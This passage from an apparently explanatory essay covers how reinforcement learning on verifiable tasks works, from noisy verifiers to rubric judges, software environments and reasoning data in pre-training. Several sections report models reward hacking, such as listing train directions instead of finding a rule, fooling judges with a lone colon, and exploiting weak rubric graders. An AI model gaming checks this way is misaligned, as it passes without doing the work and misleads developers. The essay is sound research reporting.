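If the errors are random, RL can still work. Each correct answer has a 95% chance of a reward and each wrong one has a 5% chance, so correct answers do better on average. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate of false acceptances, $\rho^-$ the rate of false rejections, and $r^*$ the reward that a perfect verifier would give. The average reward is

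$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the useful signal is $J$ (here 0.9) times its normal strength. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the false rewards have increased. In a large group, this leaves the push towards correct answers about two-thirds as strong as with a perfect verifier.

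*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses $J$ to predict the outcome of training. When $J$ is above zero, errors mostly slow learning down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so $J$ does not fully explain the outcomes.

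*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise found that coding models could tolerate moderate noise when it affected every rollout in a group the same way. But its controlled experiments drew new errors each time a problem came up. A real verifier usually makes the same mistake each time, which gives the model a chance to learn the mistake.

### How training finds a flaw

Suppose a trick appears in only 0.1% of rollouts but always fools the verifier, while honest attempts pass 5% of the time. If the model simply trains on the rollouts that pass, as in the parity task, the trick's odds grow 20-fold in every round, because it passes 20 times as often as an honest attempt:

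| Rounds of training | Share of rollouts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 99% |

A developer who inspected 1,000 rollouts before training would expect to see the trick once. More optimisation makes such a small flaw matter more, because each round increases the share of rollouts that exploit it. This share grows faster on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. If honest attempts passed half the time, the trick's odds would only double each round, and it would take ten rounds to reach half of all rollouts. In practice, honest attempts also improve during training, which slows the trick's spread.

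*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting flaws in a verifier. When the flaw was triggered by the word "python", the model's true pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Another flaw worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it because the advantage was too small.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking with a more natural flaw in the verifier. Its puzzles describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a rule that separates them. A good answer might be that a train heads east if it has a red car. The verifier checked only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could also pass by listing each train's direction: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

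To detect this, the team built a second verifier that renames the trains and cars before applying the rule. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored each copy with both verifiers. The maximum reward was 10.

For about 250 steps, the copy trained with the flawed verifier scored about the same on both verifiers, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen no problem. After that, its reward from the flawed verifier kept rising while its reward from the stricter one levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. The other copy showed almost no gap at any stage. Because the two runs differed only in the verifier, this is strong evidence that the flaw caused the gap.

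Helff and colleagues found similar behaviour in released models, each tested on 1,000 puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1, which had more RL, used it 13 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the puzzles. The full GPT-5 used it only four times, so a more capable model does not necessarily use the shortcut more. These comparisons are less conclusive than the training experiment because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models.

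RL does not find every flaw in a verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with weak programming tests in which false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that hacking increased when the same exploit worked across more problems, but not when each problem had its own copy of the model. Training on every problem reinforces a trick that works everywhere, while a gap in one problem's tests may let through only one particular wrong program. Shared exploits are therefore a concern for RL on web text, where one reward rule would apply to a vast range of documents.

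### What carries over to tasks without a verifier

The limits of verification would matter less if training on verifiable tasks also improved performance on all other tasks. Karpathy is not confident that it does, and writes that progress on unverifiable tasks has to come from generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that mathematical training carried over better to other tasks when it used RL than when it used SFT, which often made models worse outside reasoning. But RL has side effects of its own. Cheng and colleagues' scores for the Qwen and Gemma models, both trained with RL on the same mathematics problems, show how uneven they can be:

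| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen started as a base model, so its large gain in conversation may mostly come from learning how to present an answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL changes which strategies a model prefers, which would help other tasks that need the favoured strategies and hurt those that need the neglected ones.

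Those tests still have answers that a program can score. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended conversation, which has no such answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics and others on conversation. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model trained on human preferences. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model.

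| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematical practice with a verifier raised the conversation score sevenfold, so a good deal carries over, but the score was still only about half of what practising conversation directly achieved. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects and scored only 30.3%, so more checkable data did not close the gap. Conversation practice also improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematical practice did.

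The advantage of direct practice may be somewhat overstated, because another language model scored the conversations and may favor some of the same kinds of replies as the reward model. But longer or more heavily formatted replies don't fully explain the gap, which remained on a second conversation test that adjusts for both.

Gains from training on checkable tasks may carry over better when the tasks resemble the skill a developer wants. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) used RL on word-association tasks to train Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All three improved at writing stories and understanding humour, though the training tasks resembled neither. But on a test that calls for unrelated words, the smallest model's vocabulary became half as varied.

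## How can more tasks be made verifiable?

Training on verifiable tasks only partly carries over to other work, so developers are trying to make more kinds of work verifiable. They can turn documents into questions with short answers, reward a model for assigning higher probability to a known good answer, have a second model grade answers against written criteria, or build working copies of the software people use.

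### Turning documents into questions

The next sentence of a document could take many acceptable forms, but a well-chosen question about the document may have only one answer. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, automated the conversion with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models:

1. A model discards documents that contain little information or make no sense out of context.
2. It labels each remaining document with a subject and up to three kinds of interested reader, such as a patient or a health journalist, so that the questions vary.
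3. It writes a question for each reader, with a short answer from the document. The question has to supply its own context, because the model in training never sees the document.
4. A final check rejects wrong answers and questions that give the answer away.

About a million documents yielded 1.2 million questions. One of the documents was Wikipedia's article on Alterna Bank, a Canadian bank that operates mainly online. The article traces the bank from its founding in 1992 as the Civil Service Loan Corporation to its federal regulation in 2000, and describes its owner, accounts and mortgages. The published example turns all this into two questions:

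- Is Alterna Bank a member of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation? (Yes.)
- What is notable about how customers reach their accounts, compared with most other direct banks? (Some can use branches.)

The questions leave out the bank's history, owner and products, whereas pre-training would have used every token of the article. They are also easy to guess. Most banks have deposit insurance, and the obvious way for an online bank to be unusual is to have branches, so a model could earn both rewards without having learned anything about Alterna Bank. The founding date would be harder to guess, but a model that hadn't already learned it would rarely earn a reward.

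Cen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 150,000 of the questions. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.1%. The average was 48.3% when the model instead got further next-token training on the source documents, and 48.7% when it was trained on the best cleaned-up version of them. A third of the gain came from one mathematics test, and about a sixth of the questions came from mathematical sources. Programming scores barely changed.

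On one benchmark, RL matched next-token training with a hundredth of the tokens from source documents. That count excludes the rollouts. With 16 rollouts of up to 2,560 tokens per question, the full run could generate as many as 6.1 billion tokens, so the method may not reduce compute.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of a document's reasoning by turning a step in the middle into a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 removes an important step and writes plausible wrong alternatives. The model in training sees the rest of the passage and chooses the missing step from nine options, so the verifier only has to check whether it chose the right letter.

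In one task, a textbook passage explains what happens when ammonia meets copper sulphate, and the model must pick the hidden step, the reaction of ammonia with water, from several options. Recognising that step is easier than thinking of it. At least two of the wrong options also have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on their two sides, so a model could reject them by counting. When Lu and colleagues offered only three options, their model tended to rely on this kind of elimination. Asking the model to write the missing step itself did not work either. It usually ignored the gap and solved the whole problem, and it failed every attempt on 83% of the mathematical tasks.

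With nine options, more than 70% of the tasks had both right and wrong answers among 16 rollouts, which GRPO needs. But random guessing would give that mix 85% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence that the tasks are suitably difficult.

Lu and colleagues found that adding new tasks helped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving on an existing set of RL tasks. Another 156 steps on the existing tasks lowered its mathematics average from 71.7% to 70.4%, while training it instead for 270 steps with 0.7 million new tasks added raised the average from 71.7% to 73.8%. Most of the tests were not multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to answer multiple-choice questions.

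Those tasks came mostly from problems with written solutions, found in mathematics forums, textbooks and programming collections. For cybersecurity, the team made 180,000 tasks, mainly from raw web pages. After 100 steps of RL, the model's average on three security tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%, with most of the gain on a multiple-choice test.

### Scoring a known answer by its likelihood

Many questions have a known answer that people can word in different ways, so a simple text match can reject correct answers. VeriFree, a method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids comparing answers. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$ and stops. The program then appends the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer. RLP does something similar with the next token of a document.

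If only one wording counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from an exact match:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$$

Suppose a piece of reasoning leads the model to the right answer 30% of the time. Ordinary RLVR would sample an answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which has the same average and less noise.

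Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects without using a separate model to check the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a checking model. On the smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. The practical benefit is that developers don't have to train a checking model or keep it in memory.

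Every reference answer had fewer than seven tokens. Length matters because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003. On long answers, nearly every rollout would get almost no reward.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, then subtracts the average the model reaches without reasoning. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. A rare synonym therefore affects the reward much less.

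Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with their method on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, and its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. By comparison, RL with a rule-based check reached 52.6%, RL with a trained checking model reached 52.0%, and their own run of VeriFree reached 49.4%.

Averaging token probabilities can make the reward insensitive to errors, because most words in a long answer are easy to predict and the answer's correctness may depend on a single word. If the probability of the word "not" in a 20-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward falls by only 0.04.

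Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tried these rewards on long answers that no verifier could check, including mathematical proofs. The models learned almost nothing from rewards based on plain probability. Rewards based on the logarithm of the probability worked, but only as well as SFT on the reference answers. The models' reasoning also became very short and stayed that way, so RL was in effect training them to imitate the reference answers.

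The earlier experiment on story writing got better results with a likelihood reward, so such rewards may also work for long texts. But most of the evidence for them comes from answers of a few words.

### Grading with rubrics

A single reference answer is a poor target for advice, explanations and essays. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should do. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, used rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts:

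1. A strong model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one by importance.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses.
3. A judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each response meets.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, and GRPO updates the model.

Suppose that someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and a response meets three of four criteria:

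| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Says to cover it loosely | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |
| Avoids recommending butter | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes |

The reward is 2.2 divided by 2.9, or 0.76. In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall score out of ten, without adding up weights.

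To find out what the rubric contributes, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctors' own criteria:

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
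| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the total gain, so the best results still depended on having good answers to start from. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main evaluations, so some of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that judge scores highly.

Models used as judges can reward responses that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a response consisting only of a colon, or of the words "Thought process:", could earn a reward from models as capable as GPT-4o, even when the judge was given the correct answer. Training judges to reject responses that stop after such an opening made them much more robust. Other biases are harder to remove. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement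 Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that claim to be correct.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far training exploits such errors. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three frontier models from different companies re-grade the responses. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three frontier models rejected.

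The rejected share on medical prompts rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. In about a third of the errors, the judge counted a criterion as met when only one of its two requirements was.

The stronger judge did not solve a second problem, that the rubrics left out some aspects of quality. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

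The likely reason is that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Under the burn rubric, a response that added ten more tips, two of them false, would lose no points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether adding more negative criteria would help.

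Developers can at least watch for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more generous, but a growing gap suggests reward hacking. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training on both kinds of reward beat training on either alone.

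### Building software environments

Much office work produces a result that a program can inspect, such as repaired code or a completed spreadsheet. An RL environment is a contained copy of the software where a model can act, and each task in it has an instruction and a grader.

Programming projects are a convenient source of verifiable tasks because developers have already recorded both problems and solutions. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a pipeline that collects issue reports with the code changes that resolved them, filters out poor ones and sets up each project so that its code runs. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. The company also built an environment for making slides, where a program renders the slides and checks their layout, which can reveal text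 that runs off the page but not a weak argument.

More environments seem to help. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained three copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate a computer, using 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks and otherwise identical settings. All three started at 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The copies with more tasks scored higher throughout training, and the one with 12,000 showed no sign of levelling off. In *Weblica* (2026), SFT followed by RL on reproducible copies of web pages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a web browsing test from 28.6% to 39.2%.

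Environments built by people are expensive. For an Epoch AI article in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Most estimated a price between \$200 and \$2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website costs about \$20,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around \$300,000. If 300 tasks share the Slack copy, it adds \$1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

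Training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about \$2,400 on compute to train on each task. If a cheap task has a faulty grader, the wasted compute can therefore cost more than the developer saved on the task.

Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of quality. A model may search the web for the solution, or look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work is harder than finding them, so quality is hard to maintain as production grows.

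Building environments automatically is far cheaper. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a full cost of \$2.90 to \$11.80 per environment across four kinds of work, with software engineering the most expensive. At those prices, adding environments was the best use of money for data, and it would remain so until each environment cost about \$40. That result may not hold for a developer who pays \$2,000 per task, although frontier developers also spend more on each rollout.

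Running the environments adds overhead that mathematics problems don't have. As *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, every rollout needs its own copy of the software, which the system has to set up, run and reset. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) lets rollouts share the parts of the software that don't change, which increased rollout throughput by up to 6.2 times and cut memory per environment to about a ninth.

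### Breadth, cost and scale

Developers can also combine these methods. They could generate questions from documents and score the answers by likelihood, or use a rubric to grade a report that a model wrote in an office environment.

| Method | What it covers | Cost | Reliability of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from documents | Facts and reasoning steps in existing text | A few model calls per task | Good when the question is sound, but guesses also earn rewards |
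| Likelihood of a reference answer | Questions with a known answer | One extra pass per rollout, with no judge | Good for a few words, poor for long answers |
| Rubrics and judges | Almost any written response | One rubric per task and a judge's reading of every rollout | Depends on the judge and on what the rubric omits |
| Software environments | Work that leaves a result in software | About \$3–12 if automatic, usually \$200–2,000 if bought | Good when tests cover the whole task, but loopholes are common |

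Environments have the clearest record of use at scale in 2026. Z.ai used thousands of them to train a large released model, and other developers buy them in quantity. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on them over the following year. Rubrics are also used commercially, and Barber and Denain describe a model with a rubric as one of the usual kinds of grader. The evidence for the other two methods comes from smaller models. *Webscale-RL* and *Golden Goose* each produced about a million tasks but trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the main tests of VeriFree and *RLPR* used models with up to 8 billion.

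Even the well-funded methods cover little compared with pre-training, which uses billions of documents. At current prices, buying a million tasks would cost between \$200 million and \$2 billion, and training on them at Mechanize's rate would cost another \$2.4 billion in compute.

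## Should reasoning data move into pre-training?

Verifiable tasks are expensive to buy or build, but developers can also shift the split by leaving RL as it is and adding more worked reasoning to pre-training. A worked solution needs no verifier and, by the chess study's FLOP count, takes 40% less compute per token than a rollout.

### Can later training catch up?

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The control model saw only a general mix of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers. One model's questions and answers came from a large, varied collection of uneven quality, another's from 1.2 million long solutions written by strong models, and the third's from both. The team then used SFT to train all four models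 on the long solutions, and trained two of them further with RL.

| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Small, high quality | 55.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Large, varied | 64.1% | 46.7% | – |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The scores fall after pre-training because the later tests are harder, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The model that saw both collections led the control by 11 points after pre-training, 21 after SFT and 19 after RL. Akter and colleagues say that the advantage compounds, but because the tests changed, the figures show only that it lasted. That is still notable, since most of the gains from running RL on web text shrank once the models went through ordinary RLVR.

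To see if the control could catch up, the team doubled its SFT data. The control then reached 34.0%, 3 points behind the weakest of the other three models. But pre-training for those three had included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. The standard SFT used 4.8 million examples, so if an example averages 5,000 tokens, the doubled SFT data comes to only 48 billion tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the control would do with an equal amount of reasoning data added after pre-training.

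Post-training may also have made the control model worse. Its average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47% after pre-training to 39% after RL, while the model with both collections rose from 54% to 65%. The prompts differed between stages, but the control's decline probably accounts for some of the final lead.

Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pre-training and quality matters most in SFT. The claim about SFT is well supported, because SFT on the small collection gave an average of 45.0%, compared with 31.5% for the large one. The claim about pre-training is less certain, because repetition could explain the small collection's poor result there just as well as a lack of variety could. Its 1.2 million solutions would have to average about 170,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition, so the model must have read them many times.

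Newer experiments on software agents also find that an early lead survives RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with 100 billion tokens of mid-training led its control on SWE-bench Verified by 2.0 points after SFT and by 2.6 after RL, though the RL lasted only 20 steps. *MidTool* (2026) reports that models with and without mid-training on tool use ended RL with similar rewards, but the mid-trained models did better on outside tests.

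### How early should it start?

Akter and colleagues compared reasoning data throughout pre-training with reasoning data only in SFT. They did not test adding it in mid-training.

Some evidence favors waiting until pre-training is finished. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same mid-training to a 3-billion-parameter Granite model at three points. The model scored 9.4% and 10.0% on the 2024 AIME when mid-training started from the two earlier checkpoints, and 23.6% when it started from the finished base model. The finished model had also received more pre-training, which may account for some of the difference.

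In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a separate mid-training stage with a gradual approach. Their models had 124 million parameters, and the data consisted of 20 billion pre-training tokens plus 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles. In the gradual approach, they mixed the puzzles into the last part of pre-training and kept some during RL. This gave higher accuracy at the smallest and largest total compute budgets, while separate stages did better in between. On the main test, separate stages gave the best accuracy before RL, but the best gradual runs were ahead after it.

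### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

Training on extra reasoning data uses compute that could go to RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* compares the two uses directly. Its models have 100 million parameters and learn from generated arithmetic word problems, with difficulty measured by the number of operations. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving RL 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of it.

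A 20% share for RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems with 11 to 14 operations. The 80% share did best on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered. Mid-training followed by RL also beat RL alone on these harder problems, by 10.8%. The best split therefore depends on how far the target problems lie beyond the training examples. These RL shares exclude pre-training, which used about ten times as many tokens as the budget being divided, so they are not comparable with the optimal RL share in the chess study.

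A second experiment tested how much pre-training data from a setting RL needs to extend longer reasoning to it. Pre-training included problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used problems of every length from both. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, RL failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, so a small amount of simple data was enough when the model had already learned longer reasoning in the first setting.

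*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied the same stages with ordinary text. The team trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through pre-training on educational web pages, mid-training on mathematical pages, SFT and RL. Without the mathematical pages, RL sometimes left a 1-billion-parameter model with a lower pass@16 than SFT alone. As the amount of mathematical text increased, RL improved performance more, until the benefit levelled off at around 32 billion tokens.

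A larger model was no substitute for enough text:

| Model and pre-training text | Mathematics score after RL |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 20.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 15.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 17.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 27.8% |

The models in the first two rows used the same pre-training compute, and the smaller one did better. The larger model outperformed it only when both were trained on the same amount of text and that amount was large enough. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics increased the gain from RL more than quadrupling the model's size did.

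### Coverage, habits or format?

Reasoning data in pre-training could help RL by improving coverage, which gives RL more correct solutions to reinforce. It could teach habits useful on many problems, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. Or it could simply teach the model how to set out an answer and when to stop.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same RL on mathematics problems to train a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters. Qwen improved steadily and its answers grew longer. Llama barely improved, and it typically began its responses with a boxed answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

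The team then gave Llama 220 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly mathematical web pages, with more worked reasoning in the last 20 billion. After RL, the best version matched Qwen. In shorter trials, 20 billion tokens from one collection of mathematical pages greatly improved RL results, while the same amount from another hardly helped and did not stop the repetition. But better pages may improve both the reasoning and the layout of answers, and Wang and colleagues leave separating the two effects to later work.

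Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran RL on the number puzzle Countdown with the same two base models. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama. To isolate the effect of these habits, the team fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them, and Llama then caught up with Qwen.

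In one control, solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama did not need correct examples. In another, placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Further pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits also raised Llama to Qwen's level. However, Countdown suits this explanation unusually well because a player solves it largely by trying combinations and discarding the failures.

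Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated coverage from knowledge of the individual steps. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem combined two to four operations. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gave these results:

| Training before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
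|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 worked combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 worked combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly but never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. A hundred examples were enough for it to start producing them, much as a little SFT was enough in the analytical model from Patel and colleagues. RL can work even when complete solutions are very rare at first. A Gemma model with no worked combinations solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each, and RL still raised its test score from zero to 48%.

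Coverage also complicates the main comparison in *PRISM*. Runwal and colleagues gave several base models about 27 billion tokens of mid-training. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model's average score on six reasoning tests rose from 11% to 29%, and RL then raised it to 42%. Without mid-training, RL left AIME scores near zero for three of four models. But for RL, they had kept only mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A weaker base model would rarely earn a reward on these problems, so the comparison put direct RL at a disadvantage.

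The same experiments also tested science on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. After mid-training on mathematics and code, Granite scored 19%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. RL on mathematics and code raised this to 36%. When mid-training also included science, the score after the same RL was 53%, even though the RL still included no science problems. Practice at giving answers could account for much of the first gain, but the science text must have contributed something beyond that.

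Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to keep the documents the same and insert reasoning into them, as Tan and colleagues at Meta did with mid-training text. After the same RLVR, models trained on the modified text scored substantially higher on mathematics than models trained on the original.

### When rollouts become training text

Much of this reasoning data comes from models that have already had RL, which creates a loop:

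1. A developer trains a model with RL.
2. The model writes many solutions, and a verifier discards the wrong ones.
3. The remaining solutions go into the pre-training or mid-training text of another model.
4. That model starts RL with better coverage, so it can practise on harder problems.

*OctoThinker* documents a case in which one company's RL benefited another company's model. For the version of Llama trained on long reasoning, solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning models made up 30% of the last 20 billion tokens of mid-training. Llama was trained on those solutions only through next-token prediction, before it had RL of its own.

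Mathematically, the two kinds of training can be almost the same. Song and colleagues use a form of RL that gives wrong rollouts a weight of zero. If $m$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, each correct one has a weight of $G/m$. Let $g_i$ be the update that next-token training would make on rollout $i$. Averaging over the whole group then gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{\text{correct } i}\frac{G}{m}\,g_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{correct } i} g_i$$

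In the baker's problem, two of eight rollouts were correct. Each gets a weight of 4, and dividing by eight gives the average over those two, which is exactly the update from next-token training on the two correct answers. If another model wrote the answers, the formula still applies, but the model being trained learns to reproduce the other model's successes instead of reinforcing its own.

This makes the RL share ambiguous. Suppose an older model used 20 units of compute for RL. Its successor uses 100 units for next-token training, including 5 on the older model's rollouts, and then 10 units for RL.

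| What counts as RL | RL compute | Total compute | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's RL stage | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| The same, plus training on old rollouts | 15 | 110 | 14% |
| The same, plus the older model's RL | 35 | 130 | 27% |

The last row counts all of the older model's RL compute toward the successor, which is too much if the developer also released the older model or used its rollouts for several successors. But the first row omits that compute entirely, even though it is a real input, and also omits the compute for writing the solutions. If 10% of attempts pass, the older model writes ten solutions for each one the developer keeps. Generating a token takes $2N$ FLOPs for a model with $N$ parameters, so each token kept takes $20N$ FLOPs to produce but only $6N$ to train on if the successor is the same size.

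### Contamination, forgetting and saturation

Reasoning data often resembles the tests that researchers use to judge it. Wang and colleagues found that questions based on sources such as GSM8K and MATH helped RL more than questions made from general web pages, but they tested on GSM8K and MATH problems. Even if no test question leaked into training, the models had practised that style of problem. Rollouts recycled from an older model make leaks harder to find, because that model can restate a test problem's solution in new words.

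*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this by using generated problems and keeping the data for each stage separate. Runwal and colleagues tested two of their models on the 2026 AIME, which came out after training had finished, so memorised answers can't explain the rise in scores during RL. The test is weaker evidence of how much mid-training contributed.

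Specialised text also displaces general text. In *PRISM*, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model's average on one group of general tests rose only from 66.2% to 66.5%. That average combined an 18-point rise on GSM8K with falls of more than 5 points on each of two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

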